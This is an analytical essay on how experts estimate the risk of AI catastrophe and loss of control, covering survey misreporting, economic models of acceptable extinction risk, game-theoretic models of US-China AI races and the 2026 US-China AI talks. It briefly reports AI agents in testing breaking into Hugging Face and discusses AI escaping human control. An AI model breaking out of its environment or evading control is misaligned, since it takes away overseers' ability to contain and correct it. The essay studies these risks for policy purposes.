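| When will AI reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| When will AI significantly surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before human-level AI? | 39% confident, 39% skeptical |
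| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |
| How much catastrophic risk should society accept for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

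Respondents' answers clustered at the high and low ends, so the 33% describes few of them well. It is also unclear exactly what they were estimating. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues omit that phrase when they present the result. If respondents didn't see it, some may have counted temporary losses of control, such as an AI agent briefly escaping a test environment.

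Many respondents evidently think people could lose control of AI without a mass catastrophe. About 87% put the chance of losing control at 10% or more, but only 26% put the chance of a catastrophe killing 10 million people that high, even though the catastrophe question covered more than twice as many years.

Some respondents may have given numbers that meant little to them. For the timeline questions, they named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of each development. Nineteen of the 111 gave years in an impossible order, such as a later year for 10% than for 50%. The team could safely correct only two of these answers, in which the respondent had reversed the order.

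The answers may also be out of date. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, is sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the results.

#### How 33% became a different claim

The press release states that 33% of respondents "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the full report, 33% is the median *probability* respondents gave. If all 111 people had answered 33%, the median would be the same, but they would all have thought that the event would probably not happen.

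The published results don't give the share of respondents who thought loss of control was more likely than not, but it must be between about a quarter and a half, since about a quarter answered 75% or more and about half answered 33% or less. The press release could therefore be right by accident.

The Institute for Security and Technology's web page for the survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, repeats the error. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili went further and called respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). A median of 33% doesn't support that, because it means at least half of respondents thought it probably wouldn't happen.

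#### What the 61% covers

Of the 56 survey respondents who gave definite answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. These 56 people were only about half the sample, but the press release gives the 61% without mentioning this.

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
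| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

So 34 people were at or above their limit, and only 25 were clearly above it. That is less than half of those who answered both questions and under a quarter of the whole sample. Yet according to a chart heading in the report, "most experts" place the risk above their own limit.

The nine people in the middle row are hard to classify because they chose ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose Dan and Eve both choose "1% to under 5%" for the risk and for their limit. Dan thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4%, so the risk is within his limit. Eve thinks the risk is 4% and would accept 2%, so the risk is over hers.

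People whose risk estimates are over their limit may still want different policies. Someone who estimates an 8% risk and would accept 2% might want to halt AI development, or might want testing rules that bring the risk down to 2%. When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. If nearly all 111 respondents answered, about 35 leaned toward safety, almost the same number as were at or above their limit. IST could check whether these are the same people by comparing the two sets of answers.

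Respondents agreed much more about specific prohibitions. 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions should be off-limits "regardless of the odds" may be more urgent than agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

The decision rule helps explain why these prohibitions are so popular. Keeping a human in charge of a nuclear launch has very little downside, so the threshold *C* / (*rL*) is close to zero, and people who think the risk is 0.1% and people who think it is 30% can both support the requirement. A ban on AI in mass surveillance had much less support (52%), perhaps because some respondents value what such surveillance can do, which makes *C* larger for them.

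About 61% also wanted the US to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. This figure is separate from the earlier 61% and covers weapons rather than loss of control in general. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. These results come only from Americans, so they don't show whether officials in China or Europe would set the same limits.

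### The Compton constant

In the survey's foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST chief executive Philip Reiner write that they wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI. The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and Compton had to decide whether the work should continue.

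In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later rejected this account. He said the physics showed that ignition was impossible, so nobody had found a small probability of it.

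Buck's story contains both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk was acceptable, and people now use "Compton constant" in different ways. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, popularized the term in 2025 for the probability that humans lose control of very powerful AI. Shanahan and Reiner use it for how policymakers weigh that risk against the benefits of AI. If a group's Compton constant is reported as 10%, it could mean that the group expects a 10% chance of disaster or that it would tolerate a 10% chance.

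The limit in Buck's story, three in a million, is far stricter than most answers in the IST survey. About a quarter of respondents would accept a 5% or greater chance of a catastrophe, which is more than 16,000 times as high. The comparison is a little unfair, since a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is much less bad than the end of all life. Compton could also rely on physicists' calculations, while AI policymakers have no equivalent.

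### Why economists' limits range from almost zero to almost certain death

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk is acceptable by comparing the danger of AI with the wealth it could create. Their answers depend mostly on how much extra wealth improves the lives of people who are already rich.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how large a chance of immediate human extinction a planner who wants the best for humanity should accept when choosing between two futures. In the first, humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. In the second, AI takes over the economy. It might share people's goals and make consumption grow by 30% a year, or it might kill everyone immediately.

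Growiec and Prettner measure well-being with a standard formula, in which *c* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and *θ* (theta) is "risk aversion":

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

When *θ* is 1, this becomes the logarithm of *c*, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being. When *θ* is above 1, well-being cannot exceed 1 / (*θ* − 1), so extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing.

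For example, suppose people now consume ten times the minimum and can take a gamble on AI that would either make them 50 times richer or kill them. With *θ* = 1, success would raise their well-being from 2.3 to 6.2, so they should accept the gamble if the chance of death is below 1 − 2.3/6.2, or about 63%. With *θ* = 2, success would raise their well-being only from 0.9 to 0.998, so they should accept only if the chance of death is below about 10%.

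In the full model, future years also count for less than the present. With a discount of 3% a year, the results are:

| Risk aversion (*θ*) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5 because most studies of how individuals behave put it above 1. The corresponding limit is 0.28% (one passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028%), and nearly every estimate from AI researchers is too high to justify going ahead. The forecast on the website Metaculus is also above the limit. According to the paper, its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

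However, the 0.28% depends heavily on how poor a person can be before life is no longer worth living. The published results fit the formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption were $47,000 a year, the minimum would be $1 a year. With a more realistic ratio of 100 to 1, the same formula with *θ* = 1.5 gives a limit of about 6.2%. That is above the researchers' median of 5%, so a 5% risk would be acceptable under the formula rather than too high. The limit rises because, as this formula measures well-being, people closer to the minimum have more to gain from growth and less to lose by dying.

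Stanford economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity to risk aversion in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which studied AI that speeds up growth but might end humanity. In one version, described by Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR), the chance of extinction is 1% each year, or about one in three over 40 years (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). When risk aversion (*θ*) is 1, people would accept that risk for a 50-fold increase in consumption. In slides from August 2025, Jones puts the highest acceptable risk at 2% or less when *θ* is 2 or 3.

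AI that makes people live longer changes the result, even when risk aversion is high. Extra money adds less and less to a rich person's well-being, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Suppose Frank has 40 years left and AI could give him 80. If he values every year equally and cares only about himself, he should accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. His grandchildren might object, because he ignores the lives they would lose.

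We can use these models to work out what follows from a value of *θ*, but not to determine which value is right for a decision about extinction. Economists usually estimate *θ* from choices about work, savings and investments, which don't put the species at risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people's attitudes to such choices may not match their attitudes to human extinction. They also cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that threatens everyone at once than to an equal risk that each person faces separately.

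#### How much to spend if AI is coming anyway

A government may be unable to stop AI but still able to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much of national income should be spent on making it safer. US agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000).

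The best level of safety spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. Jones shows that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious guesses give a ratio of 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's main calculation, which is less cautious, assumes a 1% extinction risk over about ten years, at most half of which spending could remove. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, even though the model gives no weight to future generations. If the other assumptions stay the same, safety spending is worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds roughly 0.25%.

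The AI researchers' median is well above that threshold. The superforecasters' estimate for a single decade would probably be below it, since in the 2022 tournament they gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100. Finding out which group is right would therefore change the decision, unlike settling the argument over 5% and 20%.

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would pay far more. Even with *θ* = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption *every year* to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in this future grows by 30% a year, so giving up that much only sets people back by about seven years. The future is so valuable that the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction to reach it, as in the earlier table, and would still give up most consumption to make it safe.

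### How much a policy would lower the risk

Forecasters have produced many estimates of *p* but few of *r*, the share of the risk that a policy removes. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues provides some indirectly, because its experts estimated the chance of catastrophe both with and without "pragmatic" safety measures. Their average estimates imply that the measures would remove about 47% of the risk from misaligned AI and about 58% of the risk from competition between developers.

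If those experts are right, the 20% value of *r* used for the cheap policy in the earlier example was too low. Raising it to 47% would lower the policy's threshold from 2.5% to about 1.1%. But the experts judged a whole set of measures, so their answers don't show what any single law would achieve. People who choose to work on AI safety may also overestimate how well safety measures work.

The IST survey asked respondents to rate each kind of policy from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). They rated testing and evaluating models highest, with 74% giving it a 4 or 5. (A summary in the same report gives 79%, perhaps because it leaves out people who were unsure.) They rated international coordination lowest, although most supported arms control agreements. They may think that treaties would work well but are unlikely, or that even a weak treaty is worth having.

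These ratings can't be put into the decision rule, because a policy rated 4 could remove 10% of the risk or 80%. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk with and without a particular law. But the difference might not show the law's effect, because governments are more likely to pass strict laws when AI looks dangerous. A forecaster who expects a strict law only after a frightening accident might reasonably give a higher risk with the law than without it. Researchers should therefore ask forecasters to estimate the risk if the law passed for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a close election.

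#### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company may create to a level such as 1% per month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company at that limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year. Three such companies would together create about 30%, if their risks were independent.

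Whether companies could meet the limit depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading company that must keep its risk below a limit close to 1% a month, but can delay its schedule by at most a year because a rival might overtake it. At full speed, the company would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, so the extra year gives it 30 months.

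Without further safety research, the most advanced model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the safety limit allows, so the company must halve the danger almost six times. Gan estimates that each halving would take 2.9 months if all the company's computing power went to safety research, for a total of about 17 months. That fits within the 30-month deadline, but if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months. The company would then have to either exceed the safety limit or miss the deadline.

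The cost also depends on how productive safety research is, which is uncertain. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest version of a strategy of doing safety research first and then resuming development would cost customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. If productivity is near the lowest level at which a similar strategy can keep both promises, the cost would rise to 13%. The chance of catastrophe would then be 8%, compared with 75% if development continued at full speed, a reduction of about 89%.

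Those numbers make the policy look well worth adopting, but they depend heavily on the starting risk of 75%. Gan took that figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters are far more worried than most AI researchers, and the assumed productivity also rests on the group's judgments. Someone who starts from 5% shouldn't assume that the same policy would remove 89% of their smaller risk, because they probably also disagree with the group about how AI systems behave.

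### Who should set the limit

Even if *p* and *r* were known exactly, the decision would depend on whose costs and losses are counted. Suppose a company would pay the whole $0.5 trillion cost of the cheap policy but could lose at most its own value, $1 trillion, in a catastrophe. Its threshold would be 0.5 / (0.2 × 1), or 250%. No probability can be that high, so the policy would never make commercial sense for the company, although society should want it at any probability above 2.5%. The company's executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own lives. But Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

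In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to letting such people choose the threshold at all. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have both taken over a decision that belongs to the public and its representatives.

They base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the first methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. He also recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

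By that standard, a limit of 1% a month is very lax. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a company that stayed at the limit for a year would expose each person to an 11% chance of death. That is equivalent to 110,000 deaths per million people, about 1,100 times Starr's upper limit. The rule may still be justified as an improvement if it reduces a risk that would otherwise be much higher, as the AI Futures Project could argue, but that doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable to the people who bear it.

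Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat warnings about existential risk mainly as a way to justify faster adoption of AI. They focus on military AI, where officials do cite competition with China as a reason to move quickly. But people also cite existential risk to argue for pausing or limiting AI. Their objection to experts choosing the threshold applies in both cases, because a cautious expert has no more right than a reckless one to decide what risk everyone else must accept.

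Letting the public decide would require knowing what limit people want, and polls rarely ask for one. Asking people directly for a number may not be enough, because 24% of the security professionals felt too uncertain to name a limit, even though nearly all of them had worked on AI policy. People might find it easier to choose between policies with stated benefits and drawbacks. For example, a poll could ask whether they would accept a two-year delay in new medicines to lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 3%. Their choices would show roughly where their limits lie.

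## When new estimates could make rivals willing to agree

A government that would slow AI development if it had no rival may still race when it has one. If it holds back alone, the danger remains and the rival gets the benefits of winning. A higher estimate of the risk may therefore convince two governments that racing is a very bad idea without getting either of them to stop. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how high the estimate must be before an agreement could last.

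### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, East and West, each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. A country that races alone wins a prize worth *V*, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, they develop AI safely and get *V*/2 each. Any race causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case nobody wins the prize and each country loses *D*. These are West's expected results:

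| | East holds back | East races |
|---|---|---|
| West holds back | *V*/2 | −*pD* |
| West races | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* | (1 − *p*)*V*/2 − *pD* |

If East holds back, West does at least as well by holding back too when

*V*/2 ≥ (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, or *p* ≥ *V* / (2(*V* + *D*))

The threshold is 25% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (*D* = *V*), and 10% if it is four times as bad (*D* = 4*V*). The next table shows West's results above and below the 25% threshold, with *V* and *D* both set to 100.

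| | *p* = 10% | *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Only West races | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |
| Only East races | −10 | −40 |

When the risk is 10%, West does better by racing whether East holds back (80 against 50) or races (35 against −10). East faces the same choice, so both race and get 35, although each would get 50 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two governments signed a treaty, each would have a reason to break it.

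When the risk is 40%, breaking the treaty would leave West with 20 instead of 50, so an agreement can hold. But if West expects East to race, West still does better by racing (−10) than by stopping alone (−40). The same is true for East, so two governments that both see a 40% chance of catastrophe can still end up in a race. This is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

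The survey estimates could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against winning. An agreement can hold at the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% if leaders consider a catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good. That ratio needs to be only about two at the researchers' mean of about 16%, but about 130 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A leader who thinks of extinction as the end of everything may put the ratio above 130, while one who pictures a recoverable disaster may put it below nine.

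These comparisons are rough, because *p* is the risk if somebody races, while survey answers also account for the chance that nobody does. Restraint may also carry some risk. If it left a 5% chance of catastrophe, the 25% threshold would rise to about 29%.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

The analysis so far has assumed that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which is why West always joins a race that East has started. The argument that "if we don't build it, they will" relies on the same assumption.

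Suppose instead that each racer independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. If both race, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)². With *p* at 40%, that is 64%, and West's result from joining the race falls from −10 to −46. Holding back gives −40, so West should now hold back even if East races. In general, holding back is best whatever the other country does when

*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + 2*D*)

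| West's best choice | *D* = *V* | *D* = 4*V* |
|---|---|---|
| Race, whatever East does | Below 25% | Below 10% |
| Do the same as East | 25% to 33% | 10% to 11% |
| Hold back, whatever East does | Above 33% | Above 11% |

If a catastrophe is much worse than losing the race, the game is a stag hunt only within a narrow range of risk estimates. With *D* = 4*V*, each government would want to race at an estimate of 9% and to stop at 12%, whatever the other did.

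That depends on the two risks being independent, which they may not be. If both countries use similar methods, the same flaw could make both fail, and the second racer would add little risk. With *D* = *V* and *p* at 40%, West should stop alone only if the second racer raises the total risk to at least 60%. Surveys of AI risk rarely ask how much the risk would grow if a second country joined the race, although the answer could matter as much as the overall estimate.

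### How other models treat the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, also find that a race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which agreement can hold. In their model, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still has a chance *x*, below 50%, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

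(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When *c* is larger than the left side, an agreement can hold, though it is also still stable for both countries to accelerate. The earlier threshold is a special case where a cautious country always loses to a racing one, the loser gets nothing, and *c* is *p*(*V* + *D*).

In their version, governments could become willing to agree without thinking AI any more dangerous. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%. Accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24, so an agreement can hold only if the danger lowers a country's payoff by more than 24. If a cautious country had a 45% chance of finishing first, accelerating would be worth only 4. Evidence that racing saves little time, or that the loser can quickly copy the winner, could therefore help a treaty as much as a survey that reports a high risk.

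Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, any of which may end with AGI. A country that cheats in one round can expect its rival to accelerate in every later round. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 24 and the danger is a loss of 10, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, each country earns 5 if both are cautious and 3 if both accelerate, and a country that cheats earns 6. By their formula, the threat of retaliation keeps both countries cautious if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if it has a 50% chance. News that AGI is close can therefore undermine an agreement, unless it also makes governments more afraid.

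In their 2016 paper "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled an AI race between teams with no agreement. Each team picks a level of safety from 0 to 1, and more safety makes it slower. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

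If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can reach 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would raise that level to 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster to 20%.

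Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in their model of an AI race that more teams and more enmity can make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, since a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take more risks. Abraham and colleagues object that the model leaves out why countries invest in the race. The model also treats the danger as a result of the teams' choices, so a new expert estimate can't be entered into it directly.

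### Why a shared estimate is not enough

An agreement is possible only if both governments believe the estimate, so new evidence has to persuade the less worried one. Suppose *D* = *V*, and West puts the risk at 40% while East puts it at 10%. East will race whatever West does. West will expect this and race too, unless a second racer adds a lot of danger. A study that raised West's estimate to 60% would not change this outcome.

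Each government must also be confident that the other will act on its belief. When *p* is 40%, holding back instead of racing gains West 30 if East holds back and costs it 30 if East races. West should therefore hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that East will. In the version where a second racer adds no danger, the confidence required is (1 − *p*)*V* / (*p*(*V* + 2*D*)), which gives these figures for *D* = *V*:

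| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |

So a higher estimate still helps after it has passed the 25% threshold, because it reduces the trust that each side needs.

Doubts about the other side's beliefs can start a race that neither side wants. Suppose both governments put the risk at 30%, but West thinks there is only a 70% chance that East agrees. That is below 78%, so West races. East does accept the 30% estimate, but it can predict that West will race, so it races too. To avoid this, they need common knowledge of the estimate, which means that both believe it, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows, and so on. A paper in an American journal is unlikely to create common knowledge, but a test that engineers from both countries run in the same room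 might.

Telling the other side about one's fears doesn't solve the problem. With *p* at 40%, West wants East to hold back whether West plans to hold back (West gets 50 instead of −40) or to race (West gets 20 instead of −10). West would therefore say "we are terrified and we will stop" in either case, so East learns little from it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990.

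Governments may also have a reason to *understate* their fear. Suppose the two countries bargain over the prize instead of splitting it equally. A government that believes the risk is 40% would accept as little as 20, the value of racing alone. If it can convince its rival that it believes the risk is only 10%, it can demand 80. Governments could therefore overstate or understate AI risk in public for tactical reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing.

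Inspections could make up for some of the missing trust. With *p* at 10%, a country that secretly breaks an agreement gets 80, compared with 50 for keeping it. If the other country notices early enough to race on equal terms, both get 35. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below two-thirds. Good inspections could therefore sustain an agreement even between governments that see a fairly low risk.

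In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect that the US and China would have to check each other's promises by tracking the use of computing power. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. But inspectors who track computing power would also learn how close the race is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing this can make teams less careful. The problem would be smaller if inspectors reported only whether a country was within an agreed limit.

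Brundage and Werner also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't use AI to threaten the Communist Party's rule. The model supports this advice, because a government that fears losing power if it comes second will need much more proof before it stops. At a 40% risk, the confidence a country needs before stopping rises from 50% to 67% if losing the race is scored as -100 instead of 0.

### What is known about Chinese views

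Surveys reveal little about how likely people in China think a catastrophe is. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median than others in the 2023 survey, but Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea. The Chinese public seems more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. But the question wasn't about losing control, and online samples in China overrepresent educated city residents. Chinese leaders also don't have to win elections, so public opinion may affect their decisions less.

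Official documents give a better idea of which dangers worry the two governments, though not how much. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on matters such as making AI systems reliable and transparent to users. But two governments can list the same danger even if one puts its probability at 30% and the other at 0.3%. The comparison also relied on Biden administration documents that Donald Trump has since revoked.

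The US and Chinese governments have both officially acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. They signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, mentions catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi went further at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he made safety one of the four parts of his speech and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

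That is more than a passing remark, but it is easy to say and implies no particular probability. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) adds that people in China use many definitions of "loss of control", so American and Chinese officials could agree on the phrase but mean different things.

The same report, from a left-leaning American think tank, suggests that the Communist Party probably expects an uncontrollable AI system to come from a hurried American company rather than a Chinese one. If that guess is right, Beijing could be very worried and still not want to hold back. Suppose it puts the danger from American labs at 40% and from Chinese labs at 5%, with *D* = *V*. It would want the US to hold back, but its 5% estimate for its own labs is far below the 25% at which it would hold back too. American officials may reason the same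 way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as warning of "dangerous" Chinese models and calling the lead of American labs the best defense.

#### Suspicion on both sides

In early September 2026, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks on AI: the US should separate security threats from technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules would bind its own companies. The post attacked Anthropic by name. Its author evidently suspected that American warnings about AI were a way to hold China back, which is understandable given US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

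The Center for American Progress argues that the US has already largely met the second condition. The government had pulled two of Anthropic's models from the market for weeks, and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. But the federal rules for releasing new models were secret, so Beijing could not check them.

Bessent expressed the American version of this distrust on September 8. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This correctly describes West's choice when it expects East to race, but it doesn't show whether Bessent thinks the risk is low, or thinks it is high but doubts that China would stop. If he thinks the risk is low, only new evidence about the danger could change American policy, but if he thinks it is high, a credible Chinese promise might be enough.

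### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI, the first since a meeting in Geneva two years earlier. A few weeks before, three American specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, had gone to Shanghai and Beijing to argue that loss of control threatens both countries. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), their account of the trip, they concluded that there was a basis for structured talks, though they quoted none of the Chinese officials and researchers they met.

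On September 16, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was willing to discuss AI risks the two countries share. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily described the exchanges as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi visited Washington later that month. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list doesn't mention slowing AI development. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but said analysts valued the new working groups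 as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The governments described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said its purpose was to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Guangming Online, 2026, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*). Governments can fight misuse without limiting their own most advanced systems.

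In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech, Trump was reluctant in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down, although the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slowdown in September.

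Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump spoke against global rules for AI the same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

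Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement may prevent a terrible accident, but it doesn't show that the two countries could agree to slow AI development. Neither government gains much from letting AI start a war on its own, so each has a reason to keep humans involved whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, make the same point about the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which neither side made conditional on the other's restraint. Slowing AI development, by contrast, would require both governments to give up something they badly want.

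### Which subject should come first

The Center for American Progress wanted loss of control at the top of the agenda for the September summit. It argued that the time to prepare might be short because AI companies were already using AI to build better AI. It also argued that the two governments didn't need to trust each other as long as both understood how bad losing control would be. It proposed an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the emergency line and a date for further talks, but the Chinese list of results contains none of the other proposals.

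The claim that trust is unnecessary holds only if each country would want to stop even if the other kept racing. That requires the danger to be high enough, and a second racer to add enough to it. In a stag hunt, where each country wants to stop only if the other does, two governments that fully understand the danger will still race if they don't trust each other. The proposal to publish safety research doesn't depend on trust, because a country benefits when its rival's AI systems are easier to control, even if the rival publishes nothing in return.

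MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, preferred to start with a smaller step, in which specialists from both governments would exchange methods for testing AI models and preventing cyberattacks, weapons misuse and dangerous errors. Neither side would have to give anything up, and the talks would leave out export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. China releases most of its models openly, so it would see pressure to restrict them as an attack on its industry. Formal limits could come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

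The US sent mostly technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into trade and politics.

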